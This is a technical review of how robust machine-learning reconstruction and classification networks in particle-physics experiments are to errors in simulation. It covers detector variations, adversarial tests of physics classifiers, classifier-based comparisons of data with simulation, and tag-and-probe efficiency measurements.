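Some of the clearest comparisons between learned and conventional algorithms come from liquid-argon neutrino detectors. A charged particle crossing the argon frees electrons, which an electric field pulls towards three planes of wires. The electrons induce pulses that swing both up and down as they drift past the first two planes, then land on the third. An early reconstruction step identifies which parts of each wire's recording contain a signal. The conventional algorithm mainly looks for pulses above a threshold. The learned step treats the recordings as an image, with wire number on one axis and time on the other, and also checks whether the other planes recorded a signal at the same time.

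Abratenko, Abrego-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Ionization Charge Identification in the Short-Baseline Neutrino Program Neutrino Detectors*, tested this network for ICARUS and SBND, two detectors at Fermilab near Chicago. For ICARUS they trained one version on the normal simulation and another on a sample in which ten settings changed at random every ten events:

| Setting | Normal value | Variation |
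|---|---|---|
| Noise shared by groups of wires | 1 | Standard deviation of 5% |
| Noise on individual wires | 1 | Standard deviation of 5% |
| Electron lifetime (average survival time before impurities absorb an electron) | 5 ms | 2–10 ms |
| Gain, for each of three planes | 1 | Standard deviation of 10% |
| Shaping time of the electronics, for each plane | 1.3 µs | Standard deviation of 0.05 µs |
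| Pulse shape on the middle plane | Type 7 | Any of 15 types |

They then tested both versions and the conventional algorithm under conditions at the edge of what ICARUS might experience. One sample had 20% more noise. Another had an electron lifetime of 2.5 ms, which removes up to 33% of the charge, compared with about 18% at the normal lifetime. They measured performance as efficiency multiplied by purity, where purity is the share of the regions marked as signal that really contain charge.

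On the front plane, the shifts had little effect on any method. On the middle plane, the extra noise lowered the conventional algorithm's score by 7% but did not change either network's score. *DNN-based Signal Processing for Liquid Argon Time Projection Chambers* (Bhat, Putnam and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same work, gives the conventional loss as 7.5%.

This is good evidence that a network isn't necessarily more fragile than the algorithm it replaces. The extra noise was four standard deviations above normal, and the first version had not been trained on such a shift. The researchers suggest that matching signals across planes is less sensitive to noise than a threshold is, and that the varied particles in the training sample already produced a wider range of signals than the detector shifts did. They trained networks with some inputs removed but tested those only under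 normal conditions in SBND, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Like other combined scores, this one can also hide opposite changes in efficiency and purity, so the two need separate checks.

Dead wires caused a more serious problem. In simulated SBND events, a network trained without dead wires produced false signals where the wires recorded nothing. These signals stayed within the dead region, so the rest of the image remained usable. A network trained on images with randomly blanked bands, typically about ten wires wide, learned to ignore the dead region. Bhat and colleagues still warn that the network may behave unpredictably if the detector's configuration changes substantially.

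### Beam background and missing calorimeter layers

At Belle II, an electron–positron collider experiment in Japan, stray particles from the beams leave unwanted energy in the calorimeter, and the number of these particles changes continuously. The conventional photon reconstruction sums the energy in fewer crystals as this background increases. *Photon Reconstruction in the Belle II Calorimeter Using Graph Neural Networks* (2023) compared networks trained and tested at the same background level with networks trained at one level and tested at another. The mismatch worsened the energy resolution, but the networks still outperformed the conventional algorithm. Resolution alone doesn't show whether the reconstructed energies are biased.

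*End-to-End Multi-Track Reconstruction using Graph Neural Networks at Belle II* (2024) tested a track finder in a similar way, changing both the beam background and the map of wire efficiencies between training and testing. Changing them together is realistic, because both drift while the experiment runs, but it makes a loss in performance harder to trace to one cause.

CMS is building a high-granularity calorimeter, currently designed with 47 layers, for the upgraded LHC. *GNN-based end-to-end reconstruction in the CMS Phase 2 High-Granularity Calorimeter* (2022) describes an early reconstruction network for it, trained on 8,000 simulated events. One part of the network removes obvious noise, and a graph network groups the remaining hits into particles. Sereno, Strobbe and colleagues built a toolkit for testing a trained graph network on altered showers and detector conditions (*Robustness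 of GNN-Based End-to-end Reconstruction Algorithms for HGCAL*).

Their network was generally stable when they increased the noise moderately or removed detector layers. This is encouraging because layers can fail during years of operation. But they published the result as a conference abstract without numbers, so it isn't clear how large a change in efficiency or energy they counted as stable. They also warn that training needs care with the modelling of detector noise, subtleties in the signal pattern, and sensitivity to position.

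A shower that lands a few centimetres to one side should produce the same reconstructed particle, moved by the same amount. A network that receives the coordinates of each hit can learn accidental features of the training sample at particular places in the detector. Its efficiency might then vary across the calorimeter, which would distort a measurement of particle directions. Simulation could correct for this if the network's response varied in the same way on real data, but a misaligned detector could make the two differ.

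One possible remedy is to give the network only the relative positions of hits. Schäuble, Brusamolino and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust End-to-End Machine Learning Particle Flow*, tried several versions of this idea in a similar network for ILD, a proposed collider detector. None brought a significant improvement, even when the network could learn how much to rely on relative information. However, they compared ordinary reconstruction performance, so their results don't show whether the change would help with a displaced or damaged detector.

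### Adjusting simulated pulses to match real ones

All these shifts require someone to name a cause and estimate its size. MicroBooNE, another liquid-argon detector at Fermilab, developed a method called WireMod that starts from measured differences between data and simulation. Abratenko, An and colleagues (2021), in *Novel Approach for Evaluating Detector-Related Uncertainties in a LArTPC Using MicroBooNE Data*, describe how it works:

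1. Select cosmic-ray muons that cross one end of the drift region, so that the distance their electrons drifted is clear. Muons are useful because they lose energy at a nearly constant rate.
2. Fit a bell curve to each pulse on each wire to obtain its charge Q and width σ.
3. Divide the typical charge in data by the typical charge in simulation, and do the same for the width. Measure how these ratios depend on drift distance, on position along the wire planes and on two angles of the track.
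4. In simulated neutrino events, multiply the charge and width of each pulse by the appropriate ratios.
5. Reconstruct the modified events and repeat the measurement.

For a pulse with ratios r_Q and r_σ, the software multiplies the recorded signal at each time by the new bell curve divided by the old one. The peak height changes by a factor of r_Q/r_σ, so a pulse that becomes 10% wider with the same charge also becomes 9% lower. A weak pulse can then fall below a detection threshold.

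The method doesn't require anyone to know why the pulses differ, so it can include effects that are missing from the detector model. It is also about ten times faster than a full new simulation. When the researchers measured the modified pulses again, the results agreed with the intended changes to within 2%.

A harder test used a known error in the MicroBooNE simulation: its diffusion constant was too high. Diffusion is the spreading of electrons as they drift, which widens the pulses. The researchers simulated muons with a constant 50% lower, in line with measurements, then treated these muons as data and used them to modify ordinary neutrino simulation. The modified events closely resembled those from a full simulation with the lower constant.

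For the final measurement, MicroBooNE makes a separate modified sample for each dependence (the two position coordinates along the wire planes share one). If p₀ is a quantity in the normal simulation and p_s is its value in modified sample s, its uncertainty is

σ_p = √[Σ (p_s − p₀)²].

The modifications typically changed the positions and widths of energy-loss and mass peaks by 1–2%, and changed the width of the two-photon mass peak by up to 6%. Before final energy corrections, that peak averaged 106.5 ± 0.9 MeV in data and 105.8 ± 2.3 MeV in simulation. The differences between data and simulation were about as large as the estimated uncertainties, which suggests that the method does not greatly overestimate them. The two-photon peak is a useful check because photons produce showers, while all the corrections came from muon tracks.

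MicroBooNE usually treats the whole difference as an uncertainty and does not correct the normal simulation. Its *Search for an anomalous excess of charged-current quasi-elastic ν_e interactions* (2021), which relied on deep-learning reconstruction, cites the technique in its treatment of detector uncertainties.

### NuGraph2 and the width of a pulse

MicroBooNE later adopted NuGraph2, a graph network that labels each hit as part of a neutrino interaction or as cosmic background. It also sorts hits into five types, such as showers and tracks from heavily ionising particles. In simulation, it got the neutrino-or-cosmic label right for 98% of hits and the type right for 95%. The first tests on real data went badly. *Integrating NuGraph2 in MicroBooNE Reconstruction* (Fang, 2026) shows an event in which the network labelled a large fraction of the neutrino's hits as cosmic, although it got most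 of the particle types right.

Fang traces the failure to the diffusion error. One of the network's four inputs was the width of each hit, which depends on diffusion. *Graph Neural Network for Neutrino Physics Event Reconstruction* (2024) describes a training sample that overlaid real cosmic hits on simulated neutrino interactions. The network could therefore separate cosmic hits from neutrino hits partly by using the difference between real and simulated widths. In real data, neutrino hits also have real widths, and the network classified many of them as cosmic.

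The test events had the same flaw as the training events, so the 98% accuracy did not reveal it. WireMod would probably have exposed the problem. It changes the simulated neutrino pulses to resemble real ones but leaves the overlaid cosmic pulses alone, which would have removed much of the misleading difference between the two.

MicroBooNE retrained the network on simulation with a measured diffusion constant. This helped greatly, but some bias remained, so the collaboration also removed hit width from the inputs. Removing it lowered accuracy by less than 2%, greatly reduced the bias, and improved the agreement between data and simulation in the neutral-pion mass distribution.

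Kunkler, Caratelli and Fang (2025), in *Improving the Performance and Assessing the Robustness of Machine Learning Reconstruction*, a student research report, applied the wire modifications to a selection of electron-neutrino interactions, with and without NuGraph2:

| | Conventional | With NuGraph2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection efficiency | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| Detector uncertainty on efficiency, averaged over energy ranges | 1.1 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
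| The same, relative to the efficiency | 13% | 6.7% |
| Relative uncertainty with all energies combined | 3.0% | 2.1% |

NuGraph2 slightly increased the absolute uncertainty but more than doubled the efficiency. The relative uncertainty, which is what enters a cross section, roughly halved.

The real improvement may be smaller, because the conventional selection keeps fewer than half as many events and random fluctuations therefore affect its separate energy ranges more. With all energies combined, the relative uncertainty fell by only about a third. The numbers also cover only the selection of wanted events, while a cross section also depends on the background. Still, this is evidence that NuGraph2 did not make the selection more sensitive to the measured differences in charge response. Fang's later comparison of the old and new selections also found higher efficiency with similar systematic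 uncertainties.

### Two event generators give one difference

Networks that classify jets can be more sensitive to the simulation, as in the ATLAS comparison of top-quark taggers. Ghosh and Nachman note that differences between event generators usually matter most when an analysis uses subtle correlations in the pattern of particles.

Physicists can't calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the hadrons that reach the detector. The generator Pythia models this process with stretched strings, while Herwig groups the quarks and gluons into clusters. The usual test is to run the frozen network on events from both generators and treat the difference between the results as an uncertainty of one standard deviation.

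This convention is convenient but has little statistical basis. If the efficiency is 50% with Pythia and 48% with Herwig, the quoted uncertainty is two percentage points, but the real efficiency could be 55%. The two generators might even agree because they share an error. Comparing two generators gives only one difference, which can't show how widely all plausible models would vary.

Ghosh and Nachman showed what can go wrong when developers train a network to reduce this difference. Their network used seven summary quantities to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary quark and gluon jets. They trained one version normally on Pythia jets and the other adversarially. In the adversarial version, a second network was trained to distinguish Pythia jets from Herwig jets using the first network's score, while the first was trained to classify jets and make the second network's task as hard as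 possible.

They then compared how well each version rejected ordinary jets when it kept 10% of the W jets. With normal training, the rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training reduced the difference to about 20% but made the classifier worse. However, the difference between Pythia and a third generator, Sherpa, was nearly the same with both versions. An analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would have halved the quoted uncertainty, although the network was no more reliable on jets like Sherpa's.

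Adding Sherpa to the training would remove the independent check, and another model could still differ from all three generators. Herwig and Sherpa also both use cluster models of hadronization, though in different versions, so the three generators cover a limited range of approaches.

In a second example, Ghosh and Nachman varied the factorisation scale. Physicists calculate collision rates as a series of terms and stop after the first few. The result then depends on this arbitrary scale, which they halve and double to estimate the effect of the missing terms. The network separated events with a single top quark from events with a W boson and jets. Adversarial training reduced its sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more. But when the researchers simulated the top-quark events with a more complete calculation, its performance changed at least about as much as it had without adversarial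 training.

Insensitivity to a detector setting is a more reliable gain. The electron lifetime in ICARUS has a true value at any moment, so a network that works across the whole plausible range will also work at that value, provided the rest of the simulation is correct. There is no similar range between Pythia and Herwig that is certain to include what happens in nature. *Beyond Scale Variations* (2024) proposes replacing arbitrary scale changes with parameters that represent the missing terms and have true but unknown values. This would give the uncertainty from those terms a clearer statistical meaning, but it would not solve the problem of how quarks turn into hadrons.

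### Errors that nobody varied

The main limit of altered simulation is that it tests only the errors someone thought to include. A network can be stable under every tested shift and still depend on some other detail that the simulation gets wrong.

WireMod reduces this problem by measuring differences without identifying their cause, but it describes them only by the charge and width of pulses. MicroBooNE needs separate tests for the electric field, for electrons that recombine with argon ions, and for the detector's light signals. The muon sample also provides little information about particles that ionise the argon more densely, such as protons. MicroBooNE has to extrapolate the ratios for tracks at angles above about 80 degrees, where the bell-curve fits become unreliable.

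Shifting one item at a time can also miss errors that matter only in combination. Suppose a network can recognise a particle from either of two clues, one spoiled by noise and the other by dead wires. Each problem alone lowers the efficiency by 1%, so adding them in quadrature, as is usual, gives an uncertainty of 1.4%. With both problems present, the network might lose 20% of the particles. The ICARUS sample with ten randomly changing settings partly guards against this, and the network trained only on normal simulation performed as well on it as on normal events. However, dead wires were not among the ten settings, and in the SBND example they caused a network not trained for them to produce false signals.

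## Simulation errors that standard comparison plots miss

Comparing the simulation with real events can reveal errors in parts of the simulation that nobody thought to vary. Physicists usually make this comparison in a control region, a sample of real events with well-understood content. They plot each of the network's inputs in data and simulation, and often compare how strongly each pair of inputs is correlated. According to *Shapes are not enough* (Bechtle, Flek and colleagues, 2026), the checks rarely go much further, apart from a few two-dimensional plots and a comparison of the network's output.

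If simulation and data disagree on an input, physicists can drop it, as MicroBooNE did with hit width. *Comparing Point Cloud Strategies for Collider Event Classification* (2022) describes networks that still used some badly simulated inputs, and warns that these networks could be learning unphysical correlations.

Comparing the output is useful because small errors in many inputs can add up. In the CMS calorimeter, the simulation imperfectly describes the noise, the material in front of the crystals, the inactive regions and the radiation damage. *Calibration of electromagnetic shower features in the CMS calorimeter with machine-learning techniques* shows that together these errors produce a sizeable disagreement between simulation and data in the score CMS uses to identify electrons and photons.

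In a machine-learning competition for the LHCb experiment, competitors trained networks on simulated signal and real background, so a network could score well by recognising badly simulated inputs. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) explains that the organisers compared each network's output on real and simulated events of the same decay, and required the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions to be below 0.09. This limit is loose because it allows the efficiency of a cut on the output to differ by up to nine percentage points between real and simulated events.

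### Two inputs that agree separately

Suppose a network receives two inputs, x and y, and each can be low, typical or high. The table shows how 900 events are distributed, with the simulated count first and the real count second.

| | y low | y typical | y high |
|---|---|---|---|
| x low | 100 / 110 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 110 |
| x typical | 100 / 80 | 100 / 140 | 100 / 80 |
| x high | 100 / 110 | 100 / 80 | 100 / 110 |

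Every row and column adds up to 300 in both samples, so the samples match exactly in separate plots of x and y. The linear correlation is zero in both, because high x occurs equally often with high and low y. But x and y are typical together more often in real events. If the network selects events in which both are typical, its simulated efficiency is 100/900 = 11.1% and its real efficiency is 140/900 = 15.6%. A cross section calculated with the simulated efficiency would be 40% too high.

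A two-dimensional plot would reveal this error, but with three inputs, data and simulation can agree in every two-dimensional plot and still differ. Suppose each input is either 0 or 1. In simulation all eight combinations are equally common, while in real events only the four with an even number of ones occur, also equally often. Any two of the inputs then have the same joint distribution in data and simulation. Comparing all three together would reveal the difference, but 200 inputs form about 1.3 million triplets.

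The control region may also contain too few events of the kind that matters. Nachman and Shimmin (2019), in *AI Safety for High Energy Physics*, demonstrated this with a network that used about 200 inputs to distinguish simulated Z boson jets from ordinary jets. They trained a second network to make small changes to the jets, altering each particle's momentum by at most 2%. It learned to make the first network score Z jets like ordinary jets, while barely changing the mass, momentum or score of ordinary jets.

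They then imitated a normal check in a control region of mostly ordinary jets. The altered events agreed with the original simulation in all three quantities, with χ² values of 14.7 for 14 degrees of freedom, 25.0 for 40 and 37.8 for 40. A physicist looking at these plots would have had no reason to suspect that the network was rejecting Z jets.

### CONSERVAttack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network fail, and an attack is a method of producing one. The attack in *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (Flek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) replaced inputs with random values drawn from each input's own distribution. This left the plots of single inputs almost unchanged but weakened the correlations between inputs, so a correlation check could have caught it.

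CONSERVAttack, the method of Bechtle and colleagues, also tries to preserve the correlations. Most attacks limit the change to each event, but this one limits the change to the statistics of the whole sample:

1. For each input of each event, calculate whether raising or lowering the value would make the network's answer worse.
2. Generate several candidate values in that direction.
3. For each candidate, calculate how much the input's distribution and the table of correlations would change across the sample.
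4. Choose the candidate with the smallest weighted sum of these changes, or leave the value alone if every candidate exceeds a set limit.
5. Repeat the procedure, by default skipping events that the network already misclassifies as a result.

The measure of success is the fooling ratio, the fraction of events for which the network's answer changes:

fooling ratio = events with a changed classification / all events.

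Bechtle and colleagues tested the method on a public set of simulated events from a competition to separate Higgs bosons from background. They trained a network with 30 inputs ten times from different random starting points and attacked each version. The average fooling ratio was 0.89. It was 0.675 in a second task, which used 87 inputs to separate jets in top-quark events from jets in W boson events.

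The Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero for identical histograms, measured the change in each input's distribution. Its average over the inputs was below 0.02 in nine of the ten Higgs runs. For the correlations, the relative change was the square root of the summed squared changes, divided by the square root of the summed squared correlations in the original table. It stayed below 0.2.

These changes look small on a plot, but a statistical test would sometimes detect them. With 30 inputs, a relative change of 0.2 means a typical correlation coefficient has moved by about 0.04 or more. In a sample of 10,000 events, the statistical uncertainty on a coefficient near zero is only 0.01. A distance of 0.02 would be hard to detect with 10,000 events in 200 bins but obvious with 100,000 events. Bechtle and colleagues rely on visual inspection and acknowledge that their measures have no set threshold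 for significance.

The number of inputs also matters, because with more inputs the attack can change each one less. In a toy example with two inputs, the signal formed a round cloud and the background a ring around it, and the inputs were not linearly correlated in either. The attack moved many background events into the centre, but the fooling ratio reached only 0.354 and the distributions of the individual inputs changed noticeably. The attack also became less effective when Bechtle and colleagues required it to preserve non-linear relationships between pairs of inputs, although they could test this on only 1,000 events.

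Another version preserved the distributions and correlations only in a control region and allowed unlimited changes elsewhere. The overall fooling ratio was nearly 0.8, but almost any selection fails if its inputs can change without limit.

### Changes within measurement uncertainties

A high fooling ratio is hard to interpret if the changes are larger than the detector could plausibly produce. Flek, Jungs and colleagues (2026) therefore imposed stricter conditions in *Uncovering Hidden Systematics in Neural Network Models for High Energy Physics*. Each input could change by at most three times its assigned uncertainty, which in two of their three tasks was, for example, 2% for transverse momentum and 0.1% for angles. The method also penalised changes to the distribution of each input, and it penalised shifts that mostly went in one direction so that the changes would be centred on zero,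 like ordinary measurement errors.

The tests used fast simulation and three kinds of network. A small network with 12 inputs separated top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs. A graph network used up to 50 tracks to separate quark jets from gluon jets. A transformer used tracks to classify events by whether their missing transverse momentum was above 60 GeV. Fooling ratios were 2–3%.

For each task, Flek and colleagues also applied a few simple cuts, such as minimum jet momenta. The table shows how many percentage points of signal efficiency the networks and the cuts lost on the altered events. For the networks, it compares efficiencies at the same background rejection.

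| Task | Network efficiency, original events | Loss, network | Loss, simple cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-quark pairs or W pairs | 60.0% | 2.0 ± 0.5 | 0.0 ± 0.4 |
| Quark or gluon jets | 79.4% | 1.3 ± 0.3 | 0.8 ± 0.5 |
| Missing transverse momentum | 49.0% | 1.1 ± 0.4 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |

The misclassified events were mostly close to the network's decision threshold, where a small change is enough to move an event across.

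Flek and colleagues conclude that the networks are more sensitive than the cuts. The top-quark result supports this, but in the other two tasks the gap is small compared with the quoted uncertainties. The comparison also favours the cuts, because the method searched for changes that would harm the network. A search aimed at the cuts could have moved jets from just above a 60 GeV threshold to just below it.

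The smallest network lost the most efficiency. Flek and colleagues suggest this is because its output depends on a few important inputs, while the larger networks' outputs depend on many tracks. This is plausible, but hard to separate from the effects of the three networks' different tasks, inputs and training samples.

Retraining on a mixture of original and altered events removed most of the effect. The remaining differences in efficiency between the two kinds of event were at most one percentage point, and Flek and colleagues consider them compatible with zero. However, the altered events were designed to fool the original network, so a new attack on the retrained network might expose other weaknesses.

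To turn the result into an uncertainty, Flek and colleagues propose the following procedure:

1. Set the allowed change for each input in advance, from known detector uncertainties.
2. Generate the altered events.
3. Check that the distributions and correlations still agree, and that a second classifier can't tell altered events from originals.
4. Run the original network on the altered events and take the change in efficiency as the uncertainty.

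In the top-quark example, a fall in efficiency from 60% to 58% would give an uncertainty of 3.3% on the efficiency. For comparison, the systematic uncertainty on the CMS measurement of the Z boson cross section was about 0.4%, excluding luminosity. Adding an uncertainty of several per cent to every measurement that uses a network would make many of them much less precise, so it matters whether the worst case is realistic.

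### Worst cases and real detectors

The errors in a real detector aren't chosen to mislead a particular network. Suppose 200 inputs contribute equally to a network's score and have errors of the same size. The total effect is 200 times that of one error if every error pushes the score in the harmful direction, but typically only about 14 (√200) times if the directions are random. Random errors also move some events into the selection as they move others out, which further reduces the change in efficiency.

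As expected, targeted errors reduced performance more than larger random errors did, although the tests used different networks and measures. *Topology classification with deep learning to improve real-time event selection* (2018) reports that random errors of 10% in the particle momenta reduced signal efficiency by only 1.4% at the same background rate. Nachman and Shimmin found that targeted changes of at most 1% to the momenta of particles in Z jets reduced the expected significance of a discovery by about 30%. The loss was similar for a network that used just four summary quantities.

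Real simulation errors lie between these extremes. An incorrect gain shifts many signals in the same direction in every event, whereas the attacks use a new direction for each event. Physicists can simulate a known error of this kind directly, as in the detector variations described earlier.

The researchers who developed these attacks largely accept this point. Nachman and Shimmin compare their method to a demon that alters the events, and write that "certainly no such demon exists". They argue that the test is most informative when a network passes, because hidden errors of the tested kind can then be ignored safely. If the network fails, the test gives only an upper bound on the bias, which may be much larger than the actual bias. Flek and colleagues likewise describe their shift as an envelope within assumed uncertainties, rather than a bias that must be present.

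Bechtle and colleagues propose adding an uncertainty only as a last resort. If the fooling ratio still exceeds the known uncertainties after a second network has removed suspicious events, they say physicists should first look for a missing physical cause. They also have evidence that an error can fool a network without being tailored to it. Events altered to fool one version of the Higgs network fooled versions with different random starting points about 70% of the time on average, though that average includes the version they were altered to fool.

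These are good reasons to investigate a vulnerable network, but the fooling ratio is not an estimate of bias. Even as an upper bound, it covers only the types and sizes of change that the method allows. The percentages also come from networks that classify events or jets in simplified tasks, so they don't apply to a network that finds tracks or measures energies in a full detector.

Attacks can also help physicists assess individual events. In 2024, IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, reported seven candidate tau neutrinos, with an expected background of 0.5 events. *MiniFool* (Flek, Janik and colleagues, 2025) searched for changes to the recorded signals that would reverse the network's decision on each candidate. For one candidate, changes within the assumed 10% uncertainty were enough. The other six needed an uncertainty about ten times larger, which the experiment rules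 out. When the network had mistaken simulated background events for tau neutrinos, its decisions were usually as easy to reverse as its decision on the first candidate. This doesn't prove that the first candidate is background, but one background event would be consistent with the expected 0.5.

### Training a classifier to separate data from simulation

Physicists can also search for actual differences between real and simulated events. They train a classifier to tell the two apart and test it on events it has not seen. The classifier can use combinations of inputs that nobody thought to plot.

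The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen real event a higher score than a randomly chosen simulated one. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing. *One flow to correct them all* (2024) used the test on toy samples and obtained an AUC of 0.52 after correcting the simulation. It attributes part of the remaining difference to other variables, such as momentum, rather than to the correction. With n test events of each kind, the statistical uncertainty on an AUC near 0.5 is about 1/√(6n). A difference of 0.02 would therefore be about 1.5 times the uncertainty with 1,000 test events of each kind, and almost five times with 10,000.

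The result also limits how far a simulated efficiency can be from the real one. If the best possible classifier correctly labels a fraction a of events when real and simulated events are equally common, the real and simulated efficiencies of any selection that uses the same inputs differ by at most 2a − 1. At 51% accuracy, the limit is two percentage points, which is minor for a selection that keeps 60% of events but serious for one that keeps 5%.

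However, a trained classifier may not be the best possible one. *CaloFlow* (2021) used classifiers to compare calorimeter showers from a neural network with showers from the Geant4 simulation. Classifiers given the energy in every cell have more information than those given only summary quantities, so they should find at least as many differences. *CaloFlow* suggests that the classifiers given cell energies may have had trouble learning the real differences for pions because pion showers vary so much from one to the next.

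The work of Flek and colleagues on measurement uncertainties appears to contain a similar failure. For the top-quark signal, their second classifier had an AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002, so it could not distinguish altered events from originals. Yet the original network performed worse on the altered sample, so its scores must have changed for the signal, the background or both. An AUC close to 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that two samples are the same. For example, a selection that keeps 60% of one sample and 58% of another has an AUC of only 0.51 when used alone as a classifier.

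CONSERVAttack's changes are easier to detect. Bechtle and colleagues trained a network to recognise them, and removing the events it identified reduced the fooling ratio on the Higgs dataset to 5–8%. They also trained such a network for the jet task and applied it to real CMS collisions from 2012. Even at a strict threshold, it classified about 80% of them as unaltered, nearly the same share as for simulated events. This suggests that the real events did not differ from simulation in the way the altered ones did, but it is weak evidence against other differences, because the network was trained to recognise only one kind.

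### Goodness-of-fit tests and sample size

An AUC doesn't directly give the probability that a difference arose by chance. A goodness-of-fit test does. Cappelli, Grosso and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Validate Generative Models*, used a learned version called the New Physics Learning Machine, which physicists originally developed to search for unexpected phenomena in collider data. It describes the data as a distorted version of a reference sample:

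data density = e^f(x) × reference density.

The software learns f(x), which is zero wherever the two samples agree. It then calculates

t = 2 × [sum of f(x) over the data − (N_D / N_R) × sum of (e^f(x) − 1) over the reference],

where N_D and N_R are the numbers of data and reference events. A large t suggests a real difference. To find out how large t can become by chance, the researchers repeat the whole procedure with pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

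Cappelli and colleagues tested FlowSim, a neural network that generates simulated jets quickly. They compared its jets with those from the simplified detector simulation it was trained on, using 16 quantities per jet and a million reference jets. The table gives the median significance in standard deviations.

| FlowSim jets tested | Significance |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 |
| 20,000 | 1.6 |
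| 50,000 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 7.1 |
| 200,000 | 11.8 |

FlowSim was equally accurate in every row, but its errors were indistinguishable from chance with 10,000 jets and clear with 100,000. Saying that a simulation "passed" such a test therefore means little without the sample size. Grossi, Letizia and Torre (2025) point out in *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* that the choice of settings can also affect how well machine-learning tests work.

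No simulation is perfect, so a sensitive test will reject any simulation if the sample is large enough. Badaracco, Benevedes and colleagues (2026), in *An end-to-end framework for uncertainty-aware validation of generative models*, illustrated this by fitting a bell curve to events that did follow a bell curve. The fitted mean and width were slightly off, so the test rejected the fit once the test sample became larger than the training sample.

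Their remedy is to test whether the data agree with the model within its uncertainties. The test can adjust the model's parameters, with a penalty that depends on how well the training sample determined them. In the bell-curve example, the model then passed even with a million test events. On simulated jets, the change made the same model trustworthy for test samples up to ten times larger. The method can include detector uncertainties in the same way, so a rejection would point to an error that the known uncertainties don't cover.

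Even a highly significant difference may not affect the measurement. In the earlier table of x and y, a good classifier would eventually detect that the real and simulated events differ. But if the analysis selects every event with a typical x, regardless of y, it keeps 300 of 900 events in both samples, so the efficiency is correct.

The classifier can help estimate how much a difference matters. If it is well trained on equal numbers of real and simulated events and gives an event a probability s of being real, then s/(1 − s) is the ratio of the real density to the simulated density at that point. CMS uses a ratio of this kind to correct its simulated electron and photon showers. Physicists can weight each simulated event by this ratio and recalculate the efficiency. In the table, the weight is 1.4 when both inputs are typical, 0.8 when only one is and 1.1 when neither is. Weighting raises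 the efficiency for selecting events with both inputs typical from 11.1% to 15.6%, but leaves the efficiency for selecting on x alone at 33.3%. With real events, the calculation includes only differences that the classifier has learned, and only for the kinds of event in the control region.

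## Measuring efficiency in real data with known particles

A classifier can show that real and simulated events differ, but the counting formula requires the efficiency in real data. If physicists have real particles whose identity they know without using the learned step, they can measure this efficiency by counting how often the step finds them. They don't have to understand the network or list the simulation's errors, because the count already includes their combined effect.

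### Tag and probe

The standard example uses Z bosons that decay to two muons. The Z has a mass of about 91 GeV, so a pair of muons from its decay forms a narrow peak at that mass. The method is called tag and probe:

1. Find one muon that passes strict requirements and was enough by itself to trigger the recording of the event. This is the tag.
2. Look for a second particle of opposite charge, using only loose requirements. This is the probe.
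3. Calculate the mass of the pair. If it is close to 91 GeV, the probe is almost certainly a muon too.
4. Check whether the learned step found the probe.

The probe selection must not use the step under test, because every probe that step supplied would pass and the measured efficiency would be 100%. If the learned step finds tracks in the inner tracker, the probe can be a track in the outer muon chambers. If it identifies muons from signals in the chambers, the probe can be an inner track.

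Some pairs with a mass near 91 GeV do not come from Z decays. They form a smooth background under the peak. Physicists estimate this background by fitting the mass distribution separately for probes that pass and probes that fail. Suppose the mass window contains 9,140 passing and 1,060 failing probes, and the estimated background is 20 passing and 180 failing probes. That leaves 9,120 passes among 10,000 real muons, an efficiency of 91.2%. Without the subtraction, the efficiency would appear to be 89.6%.

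If the same procedure gives 93.0% in simulation, the scale factor is

0.912 / 0.930 = 0.981.

The uncertainty from counting is √(0.912 × 0.088 / 10,000) / 0.930 = 0.003. The analyst multiplies the weight of each simulated event by 0.981 for every such muon it contains. A selection that requires two muons gets a factor of 0.962, and a cross section calculated without this factor would be 3.8% too low.

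ATLAS corrects its muon efficiencies this way, using factors from Z decays, including in the jet measurements described below. The method works equally well for a neural network and a conventional algorithm.

### What else enters the uncertainty

The statistical uncertainty from counting is often smaller than the uncertainty from the background. In the example, if the background among the failing probes is uncertain by 50 events, the scale factor changes by 0.005, which brings its total uncertainty to about 0.006. With a hundred times as many muons, the counting uncertainty would shrink to 0.0003, but the background uncertainty would stay the same unless the fit also improved.

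The measured efficiency also depends on the assumed shape of the peak. A narrow mass window can make the efficiency look too high, because it can exclude muons with badly measured momentum, which the learned step may be more likely to miss. A loose matching rule can also make it look too high, because in a crowded event the rule may pair the probe with an unrelated track and record a success. Physicists usually repeat the measurement with different fit shapes, mass windows and tag requirements, and count the resulting changes in efficiency as part of the uncertainty.

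The tag and the probe can also be correlated, because they come from the same collision and a crowded event affects both. If a strict tag requirement favours quiet events, most probes will also come from quiet events, where they are easier to find. Applying the same requirements in simulation cancels much of this effect in the scale factor, but only if the simulation describes the crowding correctly.

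### Bottom jets from top quarks

Jets are harder to calibrate than muons at the LHC because no clean mass peak identifies their flavour. Older electron–positron data allow a method closer to the one used for muons. *Modern jet flavour tagging in hadronic Z decays with archived ALEPH data* (2026) uses Z bosons that decayed to two jets in ALEPH, an experiment at CERN's previous large collider. Both jets should have the same flavour, so a strict requirement on one gives a fairly pure sample for testing the other. The study uses such samples to correct differences between data and simulation in the tagger's output.

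ATLAS instead uses top quarks, which almost always decay to a bottom quark and a W boson. *Measurement of the b-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic tt̄ events* uses collisions from 2022 and 2023 to calibrate GN2, the network that estimates a jet's flavour. It selects events with one electron, one muon of opposite charge and exactly two jets. If both W bosons decayed to an electron or muon and a neutrino, the two jets probably came from the bottom quarks.

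The selection doesn't use GN2, so it also lets in non-bottom jets, such as those from radiated gluons. In the main sample, both jets are bottom jets in only about 58% of events. ATLAS therefore has to measure the mix of jets together with the efficiency. It pairs each jet with the electron or the muon and calculates the pair's mass. Pairs from the same top quark rarely exceed about 150 GeV, so events with a heavier pair contain more non-bottom jets. ATLAS uses three groups of such events as control regions.

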